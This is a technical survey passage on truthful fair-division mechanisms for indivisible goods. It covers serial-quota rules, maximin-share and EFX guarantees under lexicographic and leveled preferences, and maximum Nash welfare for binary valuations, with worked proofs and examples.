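| Pápai (2001) | No restriction | Non-bossy, citizen sovereignty | Sequential dictatorships |
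| Svensson | Over single goods | Non-bossy, neutral | Serial dictatorships |
| Hatfield | Responsive: replacing a good with a better one improves the bundle | Non-bossy, Pareto-optimal | Quotas with an order that may depend on earlier choices; a fixed order if also neutral |
| Hosseini and Larson | Lexicographic | Non-bossy, neutral, Pareto-optimal among allocations of the same number of goods | Serial quotas |
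| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | Any strict class that contains all lexicographic preferences and is closed under renaming goods | Non-bossy, neutral | Serial quotas |

### Dropping Pareto-optimality

Babaioff and Manaker Morag do not require Pareto-optimality, and they let the rule discard goods. Their theorem covers additive, submodular and subadditive valuations without ties. It does not cover leveled preferences, because no lexicographic preference over three or more goods is leveled. It also does not cover binary additive valuations, which have many ties.

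The proof uses the fact that a truthful, non-bossy rule keeps the same allocation when agents change their reports, as long as each agent still ranks her own bundle above every bundle she ranked below it before. If an agent's bundle changed, she would have a reason to lie under either the old report or the new one. Since her bundle stays the same, non-bossiness implies that the others' bundles do too.

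When all preferences are lexicographic, Pareto-optimality follows from the other three properties. Suppose agent 1 holds x, agent 2 holds y, and both would gain by swapping.

- Change agent 1's report so that she ranks her other goods first, then y, then x, then everything else. Change agent 2's report in the same way with x and y reversed, and let everyone else rank her own goods first. By the fact above, the allocation stays the same.
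- Now exchange the names x and y in all the reports. By neutrality, agent 1 gets y instead of x, and agent 2 gets x instead of y.
- Undo the renaming. Agent 1 now holds y, and her report moves y back above x, so her bundle only rises in her ranking. The same holds for agent 2, so the allocation again stays the same and agent 1 still holds y. But these are the reports of the first step, under which she held x.

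Longer chains of trades lead to the same contradiction. Once the rule is known to be Pareto-optimal, an argument adapted from Hatfield shows that it must be a serial-quota mechanism.

For other strict preferences, the proof replaces each report with a lexicographic one that ranks the agent's own bundle first. This doesn't change the allocation, so each agent always receives the same number of goods as her quota on lexicographic reports. A version of the Control Lemma then implies that the first agent receives her best bundle of that size, and the argument repeats for the remaining agents. To cover rules that discard goods, Babaioff and Manaker Morag add an imaginary agent who receives the discarded goods.

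A truthful, non-bossy rule must treat two strict valuations identically if they rank all bundles in the same order, even if their exact values differ, because an agent would otherwise report whichever one got her the better bundle.

### Three agents and nine goods

The designer has to choose the quotas before knowing the agents' valuations. With three agents and nine goods, quotas of 3, 3 and 3 work well if each agent values all the goods equally. But suppose all three agents rank the goods in the same order, and agent 3 values the top three at 1 each and the others at almost nothing. Her maximin share is slightly above 1, since she can put one of the top three in each pile, but agent 1 takes all three, leaving her with almost nothing.

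To protect the last agent in such cases, the agents before her must take fewer than n goods in total. Each of them needs at least one, so each gets exactly one, and the last agent can have the rest. Here that means quotas of 1, 1 and 7, which guarantee the following:

- Agent 3 gets her full maximin share. Only two goods are missing, so at least one of the three piles in her best division is intact.
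- Agent 1 gets at least a third of hers. Her smallest pile has at most three goods, none worth more than the one she takes.
- Agent 2 gets at least a quarter of hers. One good is gone when she picks, so at least two of her piles are intact. They have at most eight goods between them, so one pile has at most four, none worth more than the good she takes.

Agent 2 can end up with only a quarter of her maximin share. If she values a at 4 and every other good at 1, her maximin share is 4, because she can split the goods into a alone and two piles of four. If agent 1 takes a, agent 2 gets a good worth 1. Tiny changes to the values remove the ties and keep the ratio close to a quarter.

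With n agents and m goods, where m is at least n + 2, the same count shows that the second-to-last agent has the weakest guarantee, 1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋ of her maximin share. Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2016 that no other choice of quotas gives a better guarantee. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem extends this limit to every rule that is truthful, non-bossy and neutral on additive valuations without ties. With three agents and a hundred goods, the best such rule guarantees each agent 1/49 of her maximin share. Babaioff and colleagues note that limits on deterministic truthful rules also apply to randomized rules that are universally truthful.

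Neutrality and non-bossiness alone do not cause this loss. A greedy method called bag-filling has both properties and guarantees everyone half of her maximin share on the reported values, but it is not truthful.

EF1 restricts the quotas further. If any agent before the last could take two goods, the last agent might value only those two, and she would still envy their owner after one was removed. If the last agent had three goods and everyone else had one, an agent who valued all goods equally would still envy the last agent after one was removed. The largest possible quotas are therefore 1 for everyone except the last agent, who gets 2. These quotas satisfy EF1 because each earlier agent likes her own good at least as much as either of the last agent's two.

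Babaioff and Manaker Morag conclude that a truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule that guarantees EF1 allocates at most n + 1 goods when there are no ties. With three agents and nine goods, at least five goods are left unallocated, while round-robin would give each agent three goods and satisfy EF1 with respect to the reported valuations.

Discarding those five goods does not weaken the worst-case guarantee on the maximin share. Under quotas of 1, 1 and 2, agent 3 gets the best two of the seven remaining goods, which are worth at least two sevenths of her maximin share, while agent 2 may get only a quarter of hers. Raising agent 3's quota from 2 to 7 benefits only agent 3.

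### What the agents keep private

Amanatidis and colleagues (2016) compare three assumptions about what the allocator knows. In the cardinal model, agents report a value for every good. In the ordinal model, they report only a ranking. In the public rankings model, already described for two agents, only the values are private.

A truthful rule for the ordinal model also works in the cardinal model, since the allocator can derive rankings from the reported values. A truthful rule for the cardinal model also works with public rankings, because the allocator can ignore any agent whose values contradict her known ranking. The best possible guarantee is therefore at least as good in the cardinal model as in the ordinal one, and at least as good with public rankings as in the cardinal model.

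| What the agents report | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 1/⌊m/2⌋, the best possible | 1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋ |
| Values | 1/⌊m/2⌋, the best possible | 1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋, the best possible for neutral, non-bossy rules |
| Values, with public rankings | Full share with up to four goods, otherwise 2/3; no rule can guarantee more than 5/6 with five goods or 4/5 with six or more | 2/(n+1), or 1/n^(0.5+ε) when n and m are large |

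These figures are fractions of the maximin share and apply when m ≥ n + 2. The two-agent limits assume that the rule allocates every good. Rules that use only the agents' rankings of the goods cannot guarantee more than 1/Hₙ of the maximin share, even if they are not truthful, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

When every agent except the last has a quota of one good, the rule needs only the agents' rankings of the goods, so it works in both of the first two models. In the ordinal model, it is also the best truthful picking sequence. In a picking sequence, agents pick one good at a time in a fixed order, and the rule is truthful only if each agent makes all her picks in a row.

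As with two agents, this restriction disappears when the rankings are public. With three agents, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 3, repeated until the goods run out, guarantees everyone half of her maximin share. From her first turn on, agent 2 picks first in every four picks, so she gets at least a quarter of the value of what is left at that point. Only one good is gone by then, so at least two of the three piles in her maximin partition are intact, and a quarter of their value is at least half of her share. When she values a at 4 and the other eight goods at 1, and agent 1 takes a, she now gets two goods instead of one, worth exactly half of her share.

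For n agents, the corresponding sequence gives the last agent two picks in a row and guarantees 2/(n + 1). An agent who starts early can wait longer between picks, because fewer of her piles have lost a good by her first pick. Amanatidis and colleagues space the picks accordingly and guarantee 1/n^(0.5+ε) for any ε > 0, if there are enough agents and goods. With 100 agents and ε = 0.25, this is about 1/32, compared with 2/101 for the simpler sequence.

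Even when rankings are public, agents can lie about how much more they value one good than another. The proof of the 4/5 limit for two agents uses only such lies. Suppose both agents rank six goods in the order a to f, and a truthful rule guarantees each agent more than 4/5 of their maximin share.

1. Both agents value every good at 1. Each has a maximin share of 3 and so needs three goods. Say agent 1's three include a.
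2. Agent 1 changes to uneven values, 1 for a and 0.2 for each other good, so her share is 1. Agent 2 still needs three goods, so agent 1 gets at most three and needs a among them. She must get exactly three, since she could otherwise report equal values and get a and two more.
3. Both agents have the uneven values. Each needs either a or all five other goods. If agent 2 got the five, she would have reported uneven values in step 2 and received five goods instead of three. So agent 1 gets the five and agent 2 gets a.
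4. Agent 1 values all goods equally and agent 2 has the uneven values. Agent 1 could report uneven values and get five goods, so the rule must give her five, and agent 2 gets only a.
5. Agent 2 changes to 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.25 for each of the others, so her share is 1. Agent 1 needs three goods, which leaves at most three for agent 2. Without a they are worth at most 0.8, and a alone is worth 0.7, so agent 2 must get a and at least one more good. But then she would have reported these values in step 4, so the rule is not truthful.

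### Rules that are bossy or depend on the names of goods

Nobody has characterized the truthful rules for three or more agents without assuming neutrality and non-bossiness. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a large family of them in their 2017 paper, but note that it does not contain every truthful rule. As with two agents, each agent has a menu and an endowment, and the rule carries out listed swaps, which may now involve several agents. After an agent chooses from her menu, another truthful rule divides the goods she leaves among the other agents, and her choice may determine which rule is used. All rules in the family are non-bossy.

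Control is less useful here than with two agents, where exactly one agent controls each good. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example with three agents in which nobody controls good a. Agent 1 takes her favourite good other than a. If she takes b, agent 2 picks one good and agent 3 gets the rest. Otherwise, agent 3 picks one good and agent 2 gets the rest. The rule is truthful and non-bossy, but agent 1's choice determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 can secure good a.

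Neutrality is easy to defend, because EF1 and the maximin share do not depend on what the goods are called. Non-bossiness is harder to defend. It is useful in proofs, but William Thomson (2016) criticizes it as a requirement in several settings. A rule that may discard goods can be bossy even with two agents. For example, it could give agent 1's favourite good to agent 2 and discard the rest.

The limits that Babaioff and Frosh proved in November 2026 need neither assumption and cover every truthful rule, including rules that discard goods or use lotteries. No truthful rule can guarantee more than 2/3 of the maximin share for two agents, 6/7 for three, or 9/10 for four or more. The 9/10 limit also holds for three agents who share one publicly known ranking.

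For deterministic rules, these limits are far from the known guarantees. The proof of the 6/7 limit uses three agents and nine goods, and for that case the quotas 1, 1 and 7 guarantee only 1/4. Babaioff and Manaker Morag list two open problems related to this gap: finding fairness limits for non-bossy rules that are not neutral, and for neutral rules that are bossy.

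## Preferences under which fixed quotas are fair: lexicographic and leveled

Fixed quotas are unfair to additive agents because the designer has to choose them without knowing whether the agents care more about a few outstanding goods or about how many goods they get. The designer knows this in advance if preferences are restricted to be lexicographic, where the outstanding goods matter most, or leveled, where the number of goods matters most. In each class, some serial-quota mechanism allocates all the goods and satisfies EFX. With unrestricted additive valuations, no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates all the goods can guarantee even EF1 for two agents and five goods.

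### Lexicographic preferences: one good each, the rest to the last agent

*Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of heirs dividing a house, a car and some home appliances. An heir might prefer any share with the house to any share without it, then any share with the car, and so on. To compare two bundles, she finds the best good that only one of them contains and prefers the bundle that has it.

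Under lexicographic preferences, an allocation is EFX exactly when every envied agent holds a single good. Removing that good leaves nothing to envy. If the envied agent holds two or more goods, the envious agent prefers the best of them to her own whole bundle, so she remains envious when any other good is removed.

The fair quotas are therefore 1 for each of the first n − 1 agents and m − n + 1 for the last. Each early agent chose her good when everything the last agent holds was still available, and those goods together cannot outweigh hers. So nobody envies the last agent, and any envy toward another agent disappears when that agent's only good is removed.

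The rule also gives everyone her full maximin share. An agent's best division puts each of her top n − 1 goods in its own pile and all the other goods in the last pile. Every agent before the last gets one of her top n − 1 goods. The last agent gets at least one of her top n − 1 goods unless the others took them all, in which case she gets her whole last pile.

*Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (Hosseini and Larson, 2015) shows that, under lexicographic preferences, the allocation is Pareto-optimal for any quotas that use up the goods. Suppose some other allocation harmed nobody and helped someone. Let g be the first good picked by an agent who would not hold it in the other allocation. To make up for g, the other allocation must give her a good she likes better and does not get under the rule. Every good picked before g has the same owner in both allocations,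 so the better good was still available when she picked g, which contradicts her choice.

Requiring truthfulness can make the division less even. Hosseini and colleagues show how to produce every allocation that is both EFX and Pareto-optimal by having each agent pick one good in turn and then letting the agents whom nobody envies pick the leftover goods in any order. If three agents have different favourites among seven goods, nobody envies anyone after the first round, and the agents could end up with 3, 2 and 2 goods, whereas the truthful rule always gives them 1, 1 and 5.

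Their characterization shows that this is hard to avoid. A rule for lexicographic preferences is truthful, non-bossy, neutral, Pareto-optimal and EFX if and only if it is this quota rule, for some order of the agents. The proof starts from Hosseini and Larson's theorem that only serial quota rules have the first four properties. With at least n goods, no quota can be 0, because some other agent would then hold two goods and the agent with nothing would envy her. If an agent before the last had a quota of 2 or more, everyone after her would envy her when all the rankings coincide. Under truthful and non-bossy rules, groups of agents also can't gain by coordinating their lies.

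Each of the five properties is necessary, since dropping any one admits other rules:

| Property dropped | A rule with the other four |
|---|---|
| EFX | Serial quotas in which the first agent takes two goods |
| Pareto-optimality | Discard everything |
| Non-bossiness | With four agents and four goods, each agent picks one; agent 3 goes before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 report the same ranking |
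| Neutrality | Agent 1 picks first, and the order of the others depends on whether she takes a particular good |
| Truthfulness | After one round of picks, the last agent gets all the leftovers if she envies the agent just before her; otherwise the two take turns |

Under the last of these rules, the final agent can get all the leftovers by pretending to envy her predecessor. Pareto-optimality matters less than the table suggests. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem yields serial quotas without it, so its main role is to stop the rule from withholding goods.

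No mechanism can be truthful if it must satisfy a stronger efficiency requirement, rank-maximality. A rank-maximal allocation gives as many agents as possible their favourite good, then as many as possible their second favourite, and so on. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four goods a, b, c, d, while agent 3 ranks them b, c, d, a. A rank-maximal allocation gives b, c and d to agent 3, who ranks them higher than the others do, and a to agent 1 or agent 2. The other of these two gets nothing, but she can get c by claiming it is her favourite.

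Fixed quotas also fail when preferences have ties. *Almost Envy-Freeness under Weakly Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini, Mammadov and Was, 2024) studies preferences in which an agent can be indifferent between goods of the same class, while one good of a higher class still outweighs any number from lower classes. An agent who puts all seven goods in one class cares only about how many she gets, so if she gets one she envies the agent who gets five. The paper's algorithm still finds allocations that are EFX and Pareto-optimal and give every agent her maximin share. It lets an agent exchange a good for one she values equally when someone else wants the first, and it decides who can keep receiving goods by checking who could come to envy whom. The number of goods each agent gets therefore depends on the reports, which fixed quotas rule out.

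EFX and Pareto-optimality are not always compatible for additive valuations either, even without requiring truthfulness. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an example with four agents and eight goods, all with positive values, in which no allocation has both properties. Two large goods, x and y, are worth 6 or 7 to each agent, and the six small goods are worth 11 in total. In any EFX allocation, x and y each go to an agent who receives nothing else. In one such allocation, agent 1 has x, agent 2 has y, and agents 3 and 4 share the small goods. Agent 2 would rather have three particular small goods, worth 8 to her, than y, worth 7, and the goods can be reallocated to give her these without making anyone else worse off. But agent 3 then has y and a small good, and agent 4 envies her even after the small good is removed, which violates EFX. With lexicographic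 preferences, agent 2 would not give up y for any set of goods she ranks below it.

### Leveled preferences: nearly equal quotas, smaller ones first

An agent with leveled preferences prefers any larger bundle to any smaller one. Afshinmehr, Kazemi and Mehlhorn (2024), in *MMS Approximations Under Additive Leveled Valuations*, cite the allocation of offices to university departments as a typical case. To divide m goods among n agents, Christodoulou and Christoforidis let the first n − r agents take k goods each and the remaining r agents take k + 1 each, where k is m/n rounded down and r is the remainder. With three agents and seven goods, the quotas are 2, 2 and 3.

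To check EFX, remove one good from another agent's bundle and compare what remains with the agent's own:

- If the agent has k + 1 goods, the other bundle now has at most k, so she prefers hers.
- If both agents have k goods, the other bundle now has k − 1, so she again prefers hers.
- If she has k goods and the other agent had k + 1, both bundles now have k. But the other agent picked later, so all of those goods were available when she chose her best k.

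This proof uses only the definition of leveled preferences, so it covers valuations that are not additive or even subadditive. The order of the quotas matters because, with quotas of 3, 2 and 2 and identical rankings, agent 1 would take the best three goods, and agent 2 would envy her even after the worst of the three was removed.

For strict leveled preferences, the same two comparisons characterize the EFX rules among those that are truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto-optimal. Pápai had shown that all such rules are serial quotas that use up all the goods. EFX requires the quotas to differ by at most one, since an agent with two fewer goods than another would still have fewer, and so be envious, after one good was removed from the other's bundle. When there are at least n goods, the smaller quotas must also come first.

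EFX is easy to achieve here, even though it can be impossible for better-behaved valuations. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, constructed an instance with three agents with submodular valuations over eight goods in which no allocation is EFX. It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more agents with additive valuations.

If at least one of three agents is leveled, an EFX allocation exists whatever monotone valuations the other two have. Akrami and colleagues show that EFX can fail for three agents only if every two of them conflict over some bundle B in the following way. Each of the two can split the goods outside B into two parts that she prefers to B, but she values each part of the other's split less than B with some good removed. A leveled agent cannot be in such a conflict. Each part of her own split would have at least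 |B| goods, so there would be at least 2|B| goods outside B. But each part of the other agent's split would have at most |B| − 1 goods, so there would be at most 2|B| − 2.

### What leveled agents get of their maximin share

EFX guarantees little about the maximin share when an agent values some bundles far more than others of the same size. Suppose two agents share goods a, b, c and d. Agent 1 values the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} at 1000, agent 2 values {a, c} and {b, d} at 1000, and each values any other pair at 1. Single goods are worth less than 1 and larger bundles more than 1000, so both valuations are leveled. Both agents have a maximin share of 1000, but whenever one gets a pair she values at 1000, the other gets a pair she values at 1. If agent 1 takes a and b, the allocation is EFX because both agents value any pair more than any single good, yet agent 2 gets only a thousandth of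 her maximin share.

The number 1000 could be replaced by an arbitrarily large one, so no rule, truthful or not, guarantees any fixed fraction here. Christodoulou and Christoforidis prove the same for general leveled valuations whenever m ≥ 2n.

In *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*, Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026) call two agents incompatible if there are two divisions where one agent prefers both halves of the first to both halves of the second, and the other agent prefers the reverse. They prove that three agents have an EFX allocation if at least one pair is compatible. Agents with leveled preferences have one even when every pair is incompatible.

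With fewer than 2n goods, the quota rule gives every leveled agent her full share. If m is at least n, any division that leaves no pile empty has at least n − r piles with a single good, so an agent's share is at most the value of her (n − r)-th best good. The n − r agents who receive one good choose first, so each gets a good at least that valuable. Every other agent receives two goods, which she values more than any single good.

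For larger m, further assumptions limit how much bundles of the same size can differ in value. If a leveled valuation is also subadditive, the quota rule guarantees the agent half of her maximin share. Every division into n bundles has one with at most k goods, so her maximin share is at most the value of her best bundle of k goods. When k ≥ 2, that bundle can be split into two parts with fewer than k goods each. Each part is worth less than the bundle she receives, so by subadditivity the whole is worth less than twice what she receives. No rule can guarantee more than half. The example shows this if its values are changed to 1 for a single good, barely more than 1 for an unwanted pair, 2 for a wanted pair and barely more than 2 for larger bundles.

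For submodular leveled valuations, Christodoulou and Christoforidis prove that an allocation giving every agent at least 2/3 of their maximin share always exists. This is only an existence result, but the quota rule truthfully guarantees half of the maximin share for all subadditive leveled valuations, which include the submodular ones.

Additive leveled agents do better under the truthful rule. An agent who receives k goods values them more than any k − 1 goods, and removing the least valuable of any k goods loses at most a k-th of their value, so she gets at least (k − 1)/k of her maximin share. Christodoulou and Christoforidis had also claimed 2/3, but Afshinmehr and colleagues found an error in the proof. It assumed that an agent prefers her own k goods to any k goods in her ideal division, although earlier agents may have taken some of those. For instance, three agents might share ten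 goods, of which everyone values three at 13 each and seven at 10 each. Agent 1 takes the three best, leaving agent 2 with three goods worth 30 in total, while each pile in agent 2's ideal division contains one of the three best and is worth at least 33.

Afshinmehr and colleagues then proved a guarantee of k/(k + 1), which is at least 2/3 whenever k ≥ 2, so the earlier claim was correct. Suppose r > 0 and consider the i-th agent to pick, with a quota of k. Let g be the ik-th best good in her ranking. The earlier agents took (i − 1)k goods, so at least k of her top ik remain, and her bundle is worth at least k times g. Her maximin share is at most the value of her best k goods. Because her valuation is leveled, these are worth less than the k + 1 goods that follow g in her ranking, which are worth at most k + 1 times g. If r = 0, a similar argument gives the same fraction. For k ≥ 4, the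 fraction is at least 4/5, better than the 7/9 that researchers can guarantee to all additive agents even with known true values.

### Seven goods under both sets of quotas

Suppose three agents all rank seven goods from a to g. Consider two possible sets of additive values, which all three agents share:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
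| Leveled | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Quotas of 1, 1 and 5 produce the bundles {a}, {b} and {c, d, e, f, g}. Quotas of 2, 2 and 3 produce {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f, g}.

| Values | Quotas | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Maximin share | EFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 1, 1, 5 | 64 | 32 | 31 | 31 | Yes |
| Lexicographic | 2, 2, 3 | 96 | 24 | 7 | 31 | No |
| Leveled | 2, 2, 3 | 31 | 27 | 33 | 29 | Yes |
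| Leveled | 1, 1, 5 | 16 | 15 | 60 | 29 | No |

In both cases, the allocation violates even EF1. With lexicographic values and quotas of 2, 2 and 3, agent 3 values her own bundle at 7 and agent 1's at 32, even after good a is removed from it. With leveled values and quotas of 1, 1 and 5, agent 1 values her own bundle at 16 and agent 3's at 46, even after good c is removed from it.

No quotas that use up all seven goods satisfy EF1 for all additive agents. With lexicographic agents, EF1 requires the first two quotas to be 1, so the last must be 5, but with leveled agents it requires quotas that differ by at most one. The valuations in both tables are additive, so the quotas would have to meet both requirements.

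## Goods that are either wanted or not: the maximum Nash welfare rule

Quotas no longer guarantee a fair division when agents care only about whether they want a good. Suppose agent 1 wants a, b, c and d, agent 2 wants only c and d, and each has a quota of two. Agent 1 likes all pairs equally, so she may take c and d. Agent 2 then gets nothing she wants, and she would still envy agent 1 if one good were removed from agent 1's bundle. If agent 1 wanted only a, her second pick would be wasted, perhaps on a good that agent 2 wants. A better rule has to use both agents' reports to decide each bundle.

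With binary additive valuations, each agent reports only a list of wanted goods. This limits what agents can express but makes reporting easy. In *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations*, Suksompong and Teh (2022) mention libraries that mark each book as relevant or not, and note that such reports have the same form as approval votes.

Halpern and colleagues divide the goods by maximising Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values:

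1. Discard every good that nobody wants.
2. Among the allocations of the other goods, keep those in which as many agents as possible get something they want. Of these, keep the ones with the largest product of those agents' values.
3. If several allocations remain, choose one that is best for agent 1, then for agent 2, and so on.

In the example, giving {a, b} to agent 1 and {c, d} to agent 2 yields a product of 2 × 2 = 4, while giving agent 1 a third good yields 3 × 1 = 3, so each agent gets two goods. Step 2 first counts the agents who get something because every product is 0 if some agent has to get nothing. Step 3 can use any priority order that does not depend on the reports.

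Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors showed that maximum Nash welfare (MNW) allocations are EF1 and Pareto-optimal for all additive valuations. But the rule is no longer truthful once goods can have two different positive values.

### Passing goods along a chain

With binary values, an allocation is Pareto-optimal exactly when every wanted good goes to someone who wants it. So once the rule has discarded the goods that nobody wants, each agent's value is the number of goods she holds.

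We draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first wants a good that the second holds. Suppose agent 1 wants only a, agent 2 wants a and b, and agent 3 wants b, c and d. If agent 2 holds a and agent 3 holds the rest, there are arrows from agent 1 to agent 2 and from agent 2 to agent 3. Agent 3 can pass b to agent 2, who passes a to agent 1. The agents' values change from 0, 1 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2. In any such chain, the first agent gains one good, the last loses one, and everyone in between keeps the same number.

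If the last agent holds x goods and the first holds y, the transfer changes the product of their values from xy to (x − 1)(y + 1), which is larger exactly when x exceeds y + 1. Siddharth Barman and co-authors proved in 2018 that some chain transfer improves any allocation that falls short of the maximum Nash welfare. A Pareto-optimal allocation is thus an MNW allocation if and only if no chain leads from an agent to someone who holds at least two more goods.

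Fairness follows from this test. If agent 1 envies agent 2, an arrow leads from agent 1 to agent 2, so agent 2 holds at most one more good than agent 1. Removing any good from agent 2's bundle then ends the envy, so the allocation satisfies EFX as well as EF1. Every agent also gets her maximin share. If an agent wants k goods and holds v, each of the other n − 1 agents holds at most v + 1 of those k goods. So k is at most v + (n − 1)(v + 1) = nv + n − 1, and v is therefore at least k/n rounded down, which is her maximin share.

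Halpern and colleagues also turn the test into an algorithm. They start from any MNW allocation, which earlier methods find efficiently, and go through the agents in priority order. If a chain leads from an agent to someone later in the order who holds exactly one more good, they move a good along the chain to the earlier agent. One round is enough to reach the allocation that step 3 requires.

Suksompong and Teh instead add the goods one at a time. They prove that each new good, if anyone wants it, raises exactly one agent's value by 1 and lowers nobody's, although goods already allocated may change hands. In the four-good example, suppose the goods arrive in the order c, d, a, b:

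| New good | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| c | c | nothing |
| d | c | d |
| a | a, c | d |
| b | a, b | c, d |

Only agent 1 wants b, but adding b benefits agent 2, because agent 1 takes b and gives c to agent 2. The rule also ensures that no existing agent gains when a new agent joins. With general additive valuations, MNW has neither property.

### Why lying does not pay

Suppose agent 1 hides that she wants a and b. The rule then discards both and splits c and d, so she gets one wanted good instead of two. If agent 2 falsely claims to want a and b, she still gets two goods, but they may be goods she does not want.

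Picking an MNW allocation does not guarantee truthfulness, because agents can gain by lying if ties are broken carelessly. Babaioff and colleagues, who independently found the same rule in their 2020 paper as a special case of their prioritized egalitarian mechanism, give an example in which three agents want the same two goods. Suppose ties go first to agents who ask for only one good and then to those with lower numbers. If all are honest, agents 1 and 2 get a good each, but agent 3 can get one of the goods by claiming to want only that one.

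Halpern and colleagues prove that their version is group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can lie so that every member gains. The proof is by contradiction, so suppose some coalition succeeds. Let i be the liar who would get the fewest goods if everyone were honest, with ties going to the agent with higher priority. In the honest allocation, let S contain i, everyone with fewer goods than i, and everyone reachable from these agents by a chain.

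- The agents in S hold every good that any of them wants. Otherwise an arrow would lead out of S.
- Nobody in S holds more than one good more than i, and only agents with higher priority than i can hold even one more. Otherwise a transfer along a chain would have increased the product or improved the tie-break.
- After the lie, some honest agent j in S holds fewer goods than before, and a chain leads from j to one of the liars, k. To see this, take all the agents in S from whom a chain now leads to a liar, including the liars in S themselves. If no honest agent in this group had lost goods, the group would hold more of the goods that S wants than before. It would then have taken one from an honest agent in S outside the group. But that agent still wants the good, so an arrow leads from her to its new holder, and she belongs to the group after all.
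- Agent k now holds at least one good more than i did in the honest allocation, because k started with at least as many as i and gained. Agent j now holds at most as many as i did, because she had at most one more and lost at least one. So k holds more goods than j.

If the difference is two or more, the new allocation does not maximise Nash welfare for the reported lists. If it is exactly one, j must have held one more good than i, so j has higher priority than i. Agent k must have started with the same number of goods as i, so k has no higher priority than i. Passing a good along the chain from k to j would then leave the product unchanged and favour the agent with higher priority, so the rule would have chosen that allocation instead. Both cases contradict how the rule chooses.

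A coalition can still help one of its members by misreporting, without hurting the others in the coalition. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, agent 1 wants a and b, agent 2 wants only a, and agent 3 wants only b. If all are honest, agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. If agent 1 claims to want only a, she gets a and agent 3 gets b. Agent 3 is then better off, agent 1 is no worse off, and agent 2 gets nothing.

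### A lottery instead of a priority order

When two agents want the same single good, the deterministic rule always gives it to the one with higher priority. The fractional version treats them equally by choosing a fractional allocation that maximises the product of the expected values of all agents who want at least one good. If two agents want the same three goods, each expects 1.5 of them. Halpern and colleagues prove that any given agent has the same expected value in every fractional allocation that maximises this product.

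Fractional MNW allocations are envy-free and Pareto-optimal ex ante for all additive valuations. For binary valuations, the fractional rule is also group strategyproof ex ante. Halpern and colleagues derive this from conditions that David Kurokawa, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah had given for rules that maximise the smallest value any agent receives, then the second smallest, and so on. One condition is that an agent's share must be worth at least as much under her reported valuation as under any other. It holds here because the rule never gives an agent a share of a good she does not report wanting.

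Halpern and colleagues turn the probabilities into a lottery using a method by Eric Budish and co-authors. In every outcome, each agent gets her expected number of goods, rounded up or down, so an agent who expects 1.5 goods gets one or two.

Every outcome is then an MNW allocation. Take all agents whose expected value, rounded down, is at most some number k. In the fractional allocation they hold all of every good that any of them wants, because otherwise moving a little of it from a better-off agent to one of them who wants it would increase the product. They can hold all these goods on average only if they hold all of them in every outcome. Agents with the same rounded-down value therefore share the same total in every outcome, and each gets one of two neighbouring numbers of goods, which fixes how many agents end up with each number. Halpern and colleagues show that no allocation has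 a higher smallest value than these outcomes, or a higher second smallest value if the smallest is equal, and so on. With binary valuations, the allocations with this property are exactly the MNW allocations.

The rule is thus envy-free and Pareto-optimal before the draw and EF1 after it. Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish proved in 2020 that no lottery always has all three properties for general additive valuations, even if everybody is honest.

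Halpern and colleagues left open whether some lottery with these probabilities is also truthful for an agent who knows the outcome of the draw in advance. Babaioff and colleagues analyse a simpler lottery that has this property. It draws the priority order at random and then runs the deterministic rule. It is also envy-free ex ante, but its probabilities can differ from those of the fractional rule. In their example, four agents want only the first six of twelve goods and four others want all twelve. The fractional rule gives every agent an expected 1.5 goods. In the random-priority lottery, the four flexible agents together get eight goods when they all come first in the order and never fewer than six, so they expect about 1.56 goods each and the others about 1.44. This lottery is not group strategyproof either.

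### Why unwanted goods stay with nobody

Agent 1 lost a good by hiding a and b only because the rule discarded them. If the rule had to allocate all goods and gave her the leftovers, she would get a, b and one of c and d, which is three wanted goods instead of two. A rule could prevent this by giving one leftover to each agent, since she would then get two, the same as by being honest.

This remedy fails with six goods. Suppose both agents ask only for c and d. An MNW allocation gives each of them one, and if the other four goods must also be allocated, some agent gets at least two of them. Say agent 1 gets a and b. If she really wants a, b, c and d while agent 2 wants c and d, she gets two goods by reporting honestly and three by asking only for c and d. Halpern and colleagues conclude that no rule for two agents and six goods can always choose an MNW allocation, allocate everything and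 be truthful.

Babaioff and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to truthful rules that allocate every good, maximize total value and satisfy EFX; it does not require them to maximize Nash welfare. The proof uses at least 21 goods and starts from profiles in which both agents want the same three. As explained earlier, one agent then gets two of those three goods and the other gets everything else.

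1. With 21 goods there are 1330 possible sets of three, but only 420 allocations of this kind, since there are 210 pairs and two agents who could get the pair. Some allocation must therefore occur for at least four of the sets. Say agent 1 gets a and b whenever both agents want a, b and one of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄.
2. Let agent 1 still want a, b and one of the x goods, while agent 2 now wants everything except a and b. Agent 2 could get all of that by sending her old report, so the rule must give it to her. Agent 1 again gets only a and b.
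3. Let agent 1 want a, b and all four x goods. If she got only a and b, agent 2 would hold four goods that she wants, which violates EFX. So she must also get one of the x goods, say x₁.
4. An agent 1 who wants only a, b and x₁ gets two of them by being honest, as step 2 showed. By asking for all six goods she gets all three.

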